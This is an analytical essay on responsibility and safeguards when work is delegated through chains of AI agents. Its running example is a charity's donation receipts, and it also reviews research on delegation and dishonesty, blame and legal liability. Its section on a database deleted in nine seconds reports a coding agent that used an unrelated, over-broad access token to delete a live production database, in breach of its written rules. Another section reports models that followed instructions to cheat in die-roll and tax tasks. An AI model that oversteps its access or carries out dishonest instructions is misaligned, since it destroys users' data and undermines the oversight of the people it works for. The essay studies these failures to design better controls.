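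Narrower permissions might not have prevented the loss of the 300 receipts. C had to be able to mark duplicates, and if it marked the wrong entries, B could still have removed them.

### Approval before irreversible acts

Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to get explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. In a chain, the agent about to act may be several hand-overs away from the person who can approve. B will send the 12,000 emails, so the manager's rule that nothing goes out without her approval has to reach B. A could also withhold the receipts from B until she approves them, which would be safer.

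Approval prompts are common in products, and version 1.0 of A2A adds a way to pass them up a chain. An agent can pause mid-task to ask for authorization, and the request goes up until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the A2A specification doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. For example, if the manager approves a trial batch of 20 emails, A2A doesn't specify whether B may send the other 11,980. AGNTCY promotes its own identity system as a way to fill this gap.

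### A database deleted in nine seconds

Even a single agent can do serious damage if it has more authority than its task requires. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates one such case to 24 April 2026. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a test area separate from the live service. It found that some login details didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

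To do this, the agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. The agent deleted the live database with one command, which took nine seconds. The backups appeared to be gone too.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing reservations from payments, calendars and emails. Railway's Abdelwahab later reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered all the data.

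Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process didn't make clear which to choose. As he describes them, these tokens limit where someone can act but not what they can do there. A token for managing the live service's domains presumably needs access to the live project, so even the narrowest one might have allowed the deletion.

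| Limit | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive commands | None; such rules were in place |
| Token that works only in the test environment | Blocks the deletion, but probably also the domain work |
| Token that can only change domains | Blocks the deletion |
| Approval that the agent cannot give itself | Blocks the deletion unless a person approves it by mistake |
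| Delay before a deletion becomes final | Lets someone undo the deletion |

A token that could only change domains would have been the best fit, because it would have stopped the deletion no matter where the agent found the token or what the agent believed about the volume. AGNTCY draws a similar lesson from two other cases, neither in a live deployment, and argues for attaching permissions to the task rather than to the agent.

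Written rules are weaker because the agent has to interpret and follow them. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed and had broken its rules. This explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model produced it afterwards in answer to an accusing question. The rule it quoted was about git, a version-control program, so it didn't strictly cover deleting a storage volume.

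Railway chose the delay, announcing that users now had 48 hours to undo volume deletions made through its programming interface, as they already did on its website (Railway, 2026). This protects against mistakes by agents and people, and against faulty scripts. Similarly, the charity could have the mailing company hold the receipts for an hour before sending them, so that the manager could cancel.

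### Signed reports

Since A can't inspect C, Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and send A a cryptographically signed report. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C properly. In the charity example, B might report that C received 12,000 entries and marked 300 as duplicates, and that B examined 50 of those and agreed with every one.

The signature proves that B issued the report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true or that B applied the right criterion. B is treating the job as an ordinary mailing-list cleanup, so it would approve the merged couples in good faith. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party certify B's checking process, which could expose careless checking but might not help if B misunderstood the purpose of the job.

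A can catch this mistake without relying on B's judgement. A supplied 12,000 numbered receipts, so it can ask for a delivery record for each one and look for missing numbers. An end-to-end check like this doesn't depend on how many agents handled the work in between, but it only finds errors that show in the final result.

Signed reports of this kind are still mostly a proposal. A2A 1.0 has signed agent cards, which describe what an agent can do and how to reach it. Lin (2026) warns in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* that a card doesn't give an agent permission to do anything and isn't evidence about any particular job. In February, Tomašev and colleagues found that A2A had no standard place for signed proof that an agent had completed a task properly. Prakash's prototype does include records of completed work.

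### Liability firebreaks

When a long chain fails, each party can blame the next one down. Tomašev and colleagues would limit this with "liability firebreaks". At these points in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the person for new authority. Before hiring C, B would have to either promise to cover any loss C caused or ask the manager whether she accepts C.

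An AI system has no assets, so B's promise is worth only as much as the person or company behind it. If the mailing company backs the promise, the charity has someone to claim from, although whether the law would enforce a promise made by software is a separate question. If A makes the promise, the charity gains no protection, because it runs A and would be insuring itself.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest insurance and deposits. Under their proposal, the party taking on a task deposits money before it starts and can lose it if the work is bad. The delegator has a fixed period to challenge the result and must match the deposit to do so. Suppose the mailing company deposits $1,000 and the charity has 30 days to object. If fixing the missing receipts costs $3,000, the deposit covers a third of it. If the donors don't notice until they prepare their tax returns in March, the period will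 have ended and the charity would get nothing from the deposit, though the agent's reputation score would fall.

Firebreaks remain a proposal, though some components exist. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which users authorise purchases with signed mandates and get receipts. Tomašev and colleagues see such mandates as a way to cap the money an agent can lose. But the cap applies only to what the agent spends, so a $200 mailing could still cost the charity thousands of dollars to correct. Tomašev and colleagues also note that the protocol has no built-in way to hold back payment until someone has verified the work.

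An agent can stop and ask the person even if it has no assets, and A2A's pause provides part of the mechanism. The manager would need to know who runs C, what data it would receive and what it could do without asking again. If every agent in a long chain sends her such requests, she risks approval fatigue. For a job of this size, she would do better to let A hire the mailing company but forbid A to delegate anything else outside the charity. The company's written contract would make it liable for its subcontractors.

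## Do people behave differently when they delegate by goal?

The charity's manager wants correct receipts, so she writes down the rule about dinner tickets. Suppose instead that a fundraiser had the job, and that he earned a bonus when donors gave again. He tells the agent, "Make the receipts as generous as you can." If the agent counts the full ticket price as a donation, he gets what he hoped for without asking for anything false.

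To find out whether short goals tempt people in this way, researchers have to measure how people act, how responsible they feel and how much others blame them. These three measures don't always change together, and the best evidence is on how people act.

### Ten rolls of a die

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

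In the first study, one group reported the rolls themselves. Three other groups had to leave the reporting to a simple program (not a language model), and each group instructed it differently:

- **Rules.** The participant stated which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- **Examples.** The participant chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one was sometimes too high, and one was always six.
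- **Goal.** The participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The dial fixed a total between 35 and 60, and the program altered rolls at random until they added up to it.

In the second study, people in the last three groups could either delegate or report for themselves. About half delegated, and the table includes only those who did.

| Arrangement | People in study 1 | People in study 2 | Honest |
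|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| Wrote rules | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| Chose examples | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| Set a goal | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

The two studies found almost the same percentages. The first assigned people to groups at random and gave them no choice about delegating, so the pattern can't be due to dishonest people being more eager to delegate.

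### Does a vague goal give people cover?

Köbis and colleagues explain the results by arguing that people pass up profitable lies partly because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 2, report 6" is plainly asking for a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit asks only for money and leaves the program to produce the false reports.

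This explanation accounts for the fall in honesty from 75% to 15%, but not the earlier fall from 95% to 75%. People who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, yet they cheated about five times as often as people who reported for themselves. The researchers hadn't expected this. One possible reason is that delegating reduces the number of lies a person has to tell. To claim ten sixes, people reporting for themselves had to make eight false reports, because two of the rolls really were sixes. People who delegated had to write only five false rules or turn the dial once.

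Köbis and colleagues predicted that more participants would delegate when the method was vague, but about half delegated whichever method they were given. People seem to take advantage of a vague method when they have one, but its vagueness doesn't seem to be why they delegate.

Some participants may have misunderstood the interface, although a separate group mostly predicted correctly how a program trained on each set of examples would behave. For the dial, the researchers changed the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" and got similar results. But only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so if people had set the dial at random, about 14% would have chosen it, which is very close to the real figure. Carelessness on that scale is unlikely, because about three quarters of a comparable group took the trouble to write six honest rules. Some people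 may still have seen a middle position as a fair compromise. They would have been asking for false reports without thinking of it as lying, which is close to what the researchers propose.

Participants could also gain at most 25 cents by cheating. That limit was the same for every group, so it doesn't explain the differences between them, but it makes it harder to predict what people would do with a real tax return, where they could gain more and be penalised if caught. Behaviour in die-roll tasks does predict some real dishonesty, such as dodging fares on public transport.

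### Goals written in words

People delegate to a language model by writing instructions rather than setting a dial. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and an AI agent. The writers said they wanted cheating in about 25% of the instructions, while independent readers judged that 40% asked for it. Both figures are well below the 85% for the dial, and the writers' figure is about the same as the one for explicit rules.

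This limits what we can conclude from the dial result about how people now delegate by goal. A written instruction can be as vague as a dial setting, but the writer has to come up with the words, while the dial offers "maximize profit" ready-made. The two results come from different studies, so the comparison is rough. Still, a slider for "accuracy" and "results" in a product may tempt users more than an empty text box does.

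The third study also found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from a machine than from a person. The fourth study, on tax, found a small difference. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had an agent declare their income. A 35% tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross. On average, participants wanted AI agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%. The researchers had excluded about 300 of the 993 people they recruited, mostly for giving instructions that showed they had misunderstood the task.

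A person can also get dishonest work without giving any instruction. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants see agents' past reports before choosing one. The participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### How agents respond to dishonest instructions

Köbis and colleagues then gave the written instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, and later to three other models. The people could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing cost them money. Neither the people nor the models were told whether the writer had been addressing a person or a machine.

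Nearly all agents followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. In the tax study, the four models complied about 60% of the time. Human agents complied with 25% to 40% of such instructions across the two tasks.

In the die-roll task, about 14 in every 100 people writing instructions asked the AI agent to cheat fully. Human agents would have carried out at most six of those 14 requests, and the models about 13. So even if people give human and AI agents the same instructions, the AI agents will cheat more.

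The researchers tried three warnings. The first was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, the second said that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and the third was an outright ban, "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each warning either in the system prompt, which the operator of a product writes, or at the end of the user's own message. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. The other three models mostly kept cheating unless the ban was at the end of the user's message. The ban in that position also worked best in the tax study.

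A user who wants to cheat won't add such a ban, but an employer's software can add it to every message. The charity's software could add "You are not permitted to count the value of a meal as a gift." But somebody has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the compliance rates are weak evidence of how current models behave.

### Evidence from other settings

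No independent team seems to have repeated these experiments yet. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a review by Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less honest and cooperative. Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the review, also worked on the die-roll study.

Some earlier results, however, suggest that delegation can improve behavior. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more prosocial behavior in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Delegation may do less harm when everyone loses from selfish choices.

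Köbis and colleagues mention real cases, including rental-pricing software that its maker advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued over the software in 2024. Such cases suggest that a broad commercial goal can lead to harmful methods, but they can't show whether the people who set the goal would have ordered those methods openly.

### Shifting blame to a person or a die

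Nobody could punish cheating in the die-roll experiments. At work, people might also delegate to escape blame, and *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested this with students in Zurich. Each group of four had 20 points to share. Player A could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair split of nine each for A and B and one each for the other two. A could also leave the choice to B. One of the other two players could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the rest of the group.

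In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it (version with the die) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A delegated and the die picked it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

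Delegating to a person cut A's punishment by 69%, and delegating to a die cut it by 36%. The players saw this advantage, as 56% of A players delegated when somebody could punish them, compared with only 17% when nobody could. When other students played ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five, and the punishers didn't become any harsher towards those who delegated.

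People can shift blame by delegating a choice even to someone with no real power. In Oexl and Grossman (2013), *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes, and delegators still escaped some of the punishment. Using someone only to announce a decision can backfire, though. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott found that recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more when the spokesperson delivered the bad news.

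### Do observers blame a delegator less when a machine acted?

Like the die, an AI agent can't be fined, but like B, it appears to choose. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) directly compared delegating to a machine with delegating to a person. Participants solved logic puzzles, then decided whether another player's pay should depend on their own score or an agent's. The agent was either another participant or an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to perform as well as the participants. After a bad result, delegators fared significantly better if the agent was the algorithm. After a good result, the type of agent made no difference. Participants didn't seem to expect this, since they delegated to people and machines at similar rates.

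*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest to comparing instructions with goals. About 160 people judged a story in which an AI system makes money by hacking bank accounts, rating blame from 0 to 100. The study varied how much the user had specified.

| What the user specified | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
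| Make money by hacking accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither the goal nor the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed a user who gave only the goal much less than one who also gave the method, and no more than one whose AI system had come up with the whole scheme. But the user who gave only the goal had an innocent aim, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge the fundraiser, who hopes for false receipts but deliberately avoids asking for them. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, and participants still treated the human as more of a cause, even when both did the same thing.

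Other research finds that working with AI can increase the blame people receive. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told observers about a harmful mistake by a two-member lending team at a bank, without making clear which member had caused it. Observers gave the human member 9 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI system rather than a person. The researchers did not preregister these studies (publish their planned analysis in advance).

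These results are compatible, because in both stories blame went to whoever seemed to have made the choice. In the hacking story, everyone knew that the AI had chosen the method. Nobody knew who had done what in the bank story, and participants assumed that the AI had less freedom to decide. If this pattern holds more widely, a record of who decided what could change how much blame a delegator gets. For example, the charity's trustees might blame the manager less if the log showed that the agent had decided by itself to count dinner tickets in full.

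The pattern isn't universal. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* found that participants in the US, Japan and Germany did not assign significantly different levels of responsibility to human–robot and human–human teams. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that in experiments on automated driving, people blamed the machine more in some comparisons and less in others. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI system more when they see it as having a humanlike mind, and warns that companies could use this to make the system a scapegoat.

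### How responsible delegators feel

Köbis and colleagues' explanation for the die-roll results assumes that people feel less guilty about cheating when they do it through a vague goal. They asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers. The answers therefore don't directly support this assumption, but they don't refute it either, because people who have protected their self-image may report little guilt whichever method they used, and a question at the end of a survey is a crude measure.

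Other studies don't show that working with a machine makes people feel less responsible. According to Feier and colleagues, an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp found no significant difference in guilt or felt responsibility between people who shared a decision with a machine and people who shared it with another person. In a study by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants who imagined being the human member of the lending team took 7 to 10 points more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one. They were only imagining the situation, however, and might accept less responsibility if their jobs depended on the answer.

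Honest delegators can also feel uneasy about work that went well. Several students in a study by Pochampally and colleagues were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file on their computer without telling them. When it correctly identified the final version of an assignment, students still wanted to check for themselves before submitting, because the consequences of a mistake were too serious. They evidently still felt responsible for the work they had delegated.

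## Who is responsible for the decomposition and the checks?

People can feel responsible for delegated work even when they aren't the ones who should answer for it. Deciding who should answer is harder when an agent chooses the subtasks and the checks, because a person may then have to answer for choices she never saw. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, sort supply-chain agents into five levels of autonomy. A person remains responsible for the goal at every level, but from the third level up the agent has primary responsibility for breaking it down.

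"Responsibility" in that framework means doing the work and making the decisions in it, which an agent can do. After something goes wrong, people usually want to know instead who had a duty to make sure the work was right and who deserves blame because it wasn't. People hold four main views of how delegation affects duty and blame, and some of the disagreement arises because they answer one question with an argument about the other.

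### Authority can pass on, but responsibility stays

Armies teach officers that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, and many companies apply the same rule to AI. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, requires a named person to answer for every AI output that leaves the team, however autonomous the system is. That person doesn't have to read all of the output but must accept accountability for it. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, also keeps organisations accountable for what their agents do.

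Bara's main argument is that if responsibility for the output rests with a process instead of a person, nobody has enough incentive to maintain the checks. The rule also stops delegators from escaping blame the way they did in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment.

An important difference from the military case is that giving a task to an agent doesn't make a second person responsible for it. When a colonel gives a captain a task, the captain becomes responsible too, and so has a reason to be careful.

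Critics can also object that having to answer for a failure isn't the same as deserving blame for it. A commander may have to resign over something she couldn't have prevented. Such a rule may be useful to an army, but it doesn't mean she did anything wrong.

### Responsibility follows control

On another view, each party is responsible for what it could have changed. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* quotes Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." An executive who approves an agent's role answers for that design, and an employee who reviews one exception answers only for the decision she can actually make. Jerry Caviston of Archive360 adds that an organisation must answer for how it uses an agent, though the provider may share responsibility for a defect. Both work for companies that sell to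 businesses, so they have an interest in making the customer responsible.

In the charity's case, this view divides responsibility three ways. The finance manager, as the user, controls the goal and decides what to check. The charity, as the deployer, controls her workload and which systems the agent can reach. The developer controls how well the agent plans and when it asks for help.

This fits the ordinary idea that people deserve blame only for things they could have done differently. It also protects employees who had little say. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that the person working with an AI system isn't always the one who chose how autonomous it would be, or the one who benefits from it.

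But control can be hard to trace. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* describes a "problem of many hands", in which responsibility spreads over so many decisions in a network of agents that nobody can trace it to one party. This view also seems to give the manager a reason to delegate more and check less, since her responsibility would shrink with her control.

A defender can reply that the person who delegates chose to give up control and is responsible for that choice. This reply is more convincing for a manager who could have done the planning herself than for an employee whose boss told her to use the agent.

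### Nobody had enough control

Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn can leave a "responsibility gap". As Farrag and Saber (2026) summarise the argument in *Where Accountability Lives*, an operator who can't fully predict what a system will do doesn't meet the conditions for being held responsible, and the machine can't bear responsibility either.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided the problem into four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, no official who answers to the public, or nobody who recognises a duty to prevent the harm. Closing one gap doesn't necessarily close the others. The charity could apologise and correct its receipts without being able to explain why the agent got them wrong.

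Some recent work on agents supports this view. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that responsibility in current agent systems can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced. It leaves open whether the owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent should be responsible. Romanchuk and Bondar, whom Farrag and Saber discuss, describe a similar gap inside organisations, a "responsibility vacuum" in which decisions are made but nobody has both the authority to make them and the capacity to understand them. Their analysis includes no data.

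*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) makes the formal and much narrower claim that people may be unable to bear meaningful responsibility for a system if it has feedback loops that run through both people and agents, and the combined autonomy passes a threshold. Without such loops, a system remains governable however autonomous it is. The charity's job runs mostly in one direction, from a goal to a set of receipts, so the claim probably doesn't apply to it.

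The usual reply to the gap argument is that a person can be responsible for a mistake without being able to predict it exactly. The manager couldn't have known that the agent would merge two women called Susan Clark, but anyone who has cleaned up a mailing list knows that wrong merges happen. The gap argument is more convincing when the type of failure was new, or when the person had no real chance to refuse the system.

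Another answer is to hold the agent itself responsible. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) imagines societies treating AI agents first as artifacts, then as minors and eventually as responsible individuals. Blaming an agent would achieve little at present because it has no assets.

### Responsibility follows the agreements

Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility pass along a chain of agreements. Suppose agent A hires B, and B hires C. If C's work causes A a loss, A claims from B under their agreement, and B then claims from C. B can't avoid A's claim by blaming C, because each party is responsible for the whole task it accepted. Similarly, a specialised agent may work out the subtasks, but once the delegator has agreed to them, the delegator is responsible for assigning them.

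The advantage is that everyone knows beforehand whom they answer to. Nobody has to reconstruct who controlled what inside another company's system, and each party has a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. In very long chains, where a person can't be expected to audit every agent, Tomašev and colleagues would add liability firebreaks.

Burgess also follows the links between parties but holds the receiver responsible. Under his "Downstream Principle", whoever receives a result is free to refuse it and is therefore responsible for accepting it. An agent that acts on a language model's bad advice is responsible for acting on it, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. The principle is a reminder that people can say no, but it puts too much responsibility on a receiver who can't judge the result. For example, a donor who gave $200 can see that a receipt for $650 is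 wrong, but she can't tell whether the official wording is right.

Agreements also bind only the people who make them, and the donors never agreed to anything with the charity's suppliers. The party that writes the terms can usually place the burden on the other, so a contract can settle who pays without establishing who was at fault. Farrag and Saber report that Treude read the terms of nine AI coding tools and found that providers made users responsible for correctness, no matter how much of the work the tool did on its own.

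### Does a passed check move responsibility?

Someone who delegates by goal might argue that good checks relieve her of responsibility, because every subtask has a clear criterion, a named checker and a recorded result. If something goes wrong, anyone can find the step where it happened and the person who let it through. Tomašev and colleagues give verification a similar role. In their design, it turns a provisional result into a settled one and becomes the basis for payment and liability.

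The argument works when a result fails the criterion set for it. Suppose a bookkeeper signs a statement that every total matches the bank statements, but 40 totals don't. The record shows that she signed, and most people would hold her responsible for the false statement.

It doesn't work for the two Susan Clarks, because every check on their merged record passed. Each checker can prove that the result met the criterion, but a passed check doesn't show that the criterion was right or that the subtasks together achieved the goal. Rhodes and Kang, whom Farrag and Saber discuss, accept a similar limit in their design for proving that an agent carried out its instructions. The proof can show that the agent stayed within its contract, but not that the contract was well chosen.

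So responsibility shifts towards whoever chose the criterion and how to divide the task. If the manager decided that "no name appears twice" was a good test for duplicates, the mistake was hers, even though someone else ran the test. If the agent decided it, we have to ask who let the agent decide and whether that person could have examined its choice. The manager could read a ten-line plan in a few minutes, but a plan with a thousand subtasks would be harder to read, and she would instead be responsible for using such a plan on tax documents.

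Human checkers have some responsibility beyond applying the criterion they were given. A bookkeeper who noticed that the two Susan Clarks lived in different towns should have spoken up, even if her instructions only asked her to compare totals. An AI checker may mention the discrepancy, but nobody can hold it to a professional duty to do so. Replacing human checkers with AI ones therefore removes people who might have shared the responsibility and leaves more of it with whoever wrote the criteria.

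The record may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Farrag and Saber studied 121 documents about four AI coding tools, including product manuals, providers' terms and the controls on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code. They argue that an approval shows that someone performed an action, but not what that person understood. For example, GitHub by default requires a person to click a button before it runs automated jobs on an agent's code, but that person can click it without reading the code.

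The study found nothing in the documentation that would record whether users had done the checks the terms require. Claims about what documents leave out are easy to get wrong, and other readers tested eight such claims from the study and refuted five. The paper also has not been peer reviewed. But the problem with approvals predates AI and is plausible without the study's evidence.

The named checker may not be a person. Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation describes a feature that automatically approves low-risk code changes, up to a risk limit the user sets. Cursor says this doesn't replace a full review. The approval is recorded, but the user remains responsible for the code.

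Records are still useful, but they would be more useful if they also listed who wrote each criterion, who approved the plan and what that person had seen at the time.

### Who answers for the two Susan Clarks?

The wrong merge and the two $650 receipts would be the same whether the manager or the agent wrote the plan, including the rule that no name may appear twice.

| View | The manager wrote the plan | The agent wrote the plan |
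|---|---|---|
| Responsibility stays with the delegator | The manager, for choosing a bad criterion | The manager, for relying on a plan with a bad criterion |
| Responsibility follows control | Mostly the manager | The manager, the charity and the developer, according to what each could have changed |
| There is a responsibility gap | No gap, since she could have foreseen wrong merges | A possible gap, if nobody had a fair chance to notice the problem |
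| Responsibility follows the agreements | The charity answers to the donors, and the manager to the charity | The same, unless a supplier agreed to answer for the plan |

If responsibility stays with the delegator or follows the agreements, it makes little difference who wrote the plan. Authorship matters much more if responsibility depends on control, because the manager had complete control over her own criterion but could only review the agent's.

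Even so, a gap seems unlikely in this case. She had told the agent that each receipt must be for one taxpayer, so she already knew that merging could go wrong. If she also approved a short plan that included a step for merging duplicates, she could have asked what would stop a wrong merge. She would still bear most of the responsibility, though less than if she had written the rule. The developer would bear more if it knew, but didn't warn its customers, that its agent often merged different people with the same name.

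The four views also serve different purposes here. The two donors need somebody to correct their receipts, and they shouldn't have to wait while the charity and its supplier argue about control. A rule that makes the charity answerable to the donors serves them best. When the trustees later ask whether the manager did her job badly, they need to know what she could have seen and changed.

### When an approver can fairly be blamed

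Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting experts into delegation chains merely to absorb liability.

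Someone who only approves an agent's work can easily end up being blamed for what the agent decided. Wilczek told ITPro that employees who face a long queue with little explanation will "just click through", and then take the blame for decisions the system had effectively already made. It seems fair to blame an approver only if she had enough time, the right information, the competence to judge the work and the power to stop it.

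If the agent delivers 12,000 receipts an hour before the deadline, the manager has 0.3 seconds for each, which is too little time to check them. Even a week would not be enough if she saw only names and amounts, because those don't show which records the agent merged. She would need a list of the merges with the evidence for each. ITPro's article similarly recommends that any case sent for approval should show what information the agent used and what it proposes to do.

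She is competent to judge donors' records, but other approvers may be given work they can't assess. Bara argues that checking a result is generally easier than producing it, but concedes that AI will sometimes produce work that no available person can check. In those cases he wants better verification tools, not a human review done for show.

Power to stop requires more than a "Reject" button. The manager can block the emails by keeping the account disconnected, but she may have little real choice if the trustees would punish her for missing the deadline. Farrag and Saber summarise related conditions in the EU's AI Act, under which organisations that use high-risk systems must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

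When one of these conditions is missing, the blame should move from the approver to whoever arranged the approval that way, though they may be the same person. The manager can't cite a lack of time if she started the agent on the last afternoon, or a lack of information if she never opened the list of merges.

Organisations can check whether approvals have become a formality. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make told ITPro that people who approve 99% of what an AI proposes are probably a rubber stamp. The approval rate alone can't prove that, just as the 93% acceptance rate in Claude Code couldn't prove fatigue. A better test, which Bara suggests, is to insert known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. If the manager misses most of the planted merges when she has the list and an afternoon to read it, the charity needs a different check.

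### Assigning duties by level of autonomy

An organisation can avoid some of these arguments by assigning duties before the work starts. Two frameworks from 2026 assign them by level of autonomy. One is Bara's, and the other comes from the oil company ExxonMobil and is set out in *Separating Capability from Permission* by Zheng, Dong and colleagues.

| | Bara | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
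| Levels | Four, from assisting a person to working alone within set limits | Five, from single tasks on request to running operations under a policy |
| Who answers | A named person at every level | At the lowest level, the person who started the task corrects its errors; at the highest, the delegating organisation is accountable |
| What changes with the level | How much of the output people check | What people do: execute, instruct, supervise, set goals or set policies |
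| How to choose the level | How well defined and checkable the task is, how serious errors would be, and the AI's record on that kind of task | What the agent can do sets a ceiling; risk, reversibility and readiness to accept accountability set the actual level |
| Evidence so far | An invented scenario | Two systems in use at ExxonMobil |

Zheng and colleagues distinguish an agent's abilities from its permissions. One of their systems can find and repair gaps in drilling data from a single request, but a person must approve the important repairs because an uncontrolled repair could corrupt other data. Another system, which helps engineers interpret reports from oil fields, may only give advice, because nobody can independently verify its conclusions and a wrong decision about underground equipment is hard to reverse.

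Their fourth level is closest to delegation by goal. People set the goal, the success criteria and the limits, then let the agent work without approving each step. Zheng and colleagues expect failures at this level to come more often from mistakes in design or specification than from mistakes in execution. The Susan Clark case fits this well, since every step met its criterion. But the framework doesn't assign responsibility for such mistakes at that level.

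Bara's framework does name someone responsible, but its checking rules fit the charity badly. Errors in tax receipts are serious, so a person would have to review all the output of even an agent with an excellent record, which would take 200 hours at one minute per receipt. The next tier up would allow sampling, which Bara suggests starting at 20%. A random 20% sample has only about a 36% chance of including at least one of the two Clark receipts.

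His rules for choosing a tier are more useful for the merging step. They exclude AI from tasks that are hard to verify and where an error would be serious. They also exclude an agent from a high-stakes task if it has no record on that task, which makes it hard for the agent to build one. A trial on last year's gifts would be one way to build that record.

Both frameworks expect people to define good work. Bara leaves each team to decide what to check, and Zheng and colleagues have people set the success criteria when they hand over a goal. Neither deals directly with criteria that an agent writes for subtasks it created, such as the rule about repeated names. Bara also deliberately leaves out agents that delegate to other agents.

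The charity could fill that gap by making someone responsible for the plan and its criteria, as well as for the finished receipts. The manager is the natural choice for the plan, but someone else should approve the merges if possible. GitHub similarly prevents the person who asked its agent for a code change from approving it. A treasurer who hadn't worked on the plan would have less reason to assume its criteria were right, and could be given the time to check the list of merged donors and the authority to send it back.

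## Who is liable in law when delegated work causes harm?

The charity can require its treasurer to approve the merges, but that rule doesn't determine who must compensate a donor who loses money. Suppose the Susan Clark who gave $200 claims tax relief on $650, the figure on her receipt, and the tax authority later fines her. The charity's internal division of duties doesn't bind her. To get compensation, she must show that someone legally owes it to her, and there are four main ways to do that. Details differ between countries, so the table gives only the general pattern.

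| Route | Who may have to pay | What the claimant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whoever made the promise | The other party broke it, which caused a loss |
| Negligence | Anyone who owed the claimant a duty of care | Carelessness that caused the harm |
| Product liability | Mainly the manufacturer | A defect that caused a kind of harm the law covers, usually without any need to prove carelessness |
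| Liability for another's acts | Usually an employer | An employee did something wrong in the course of the job |

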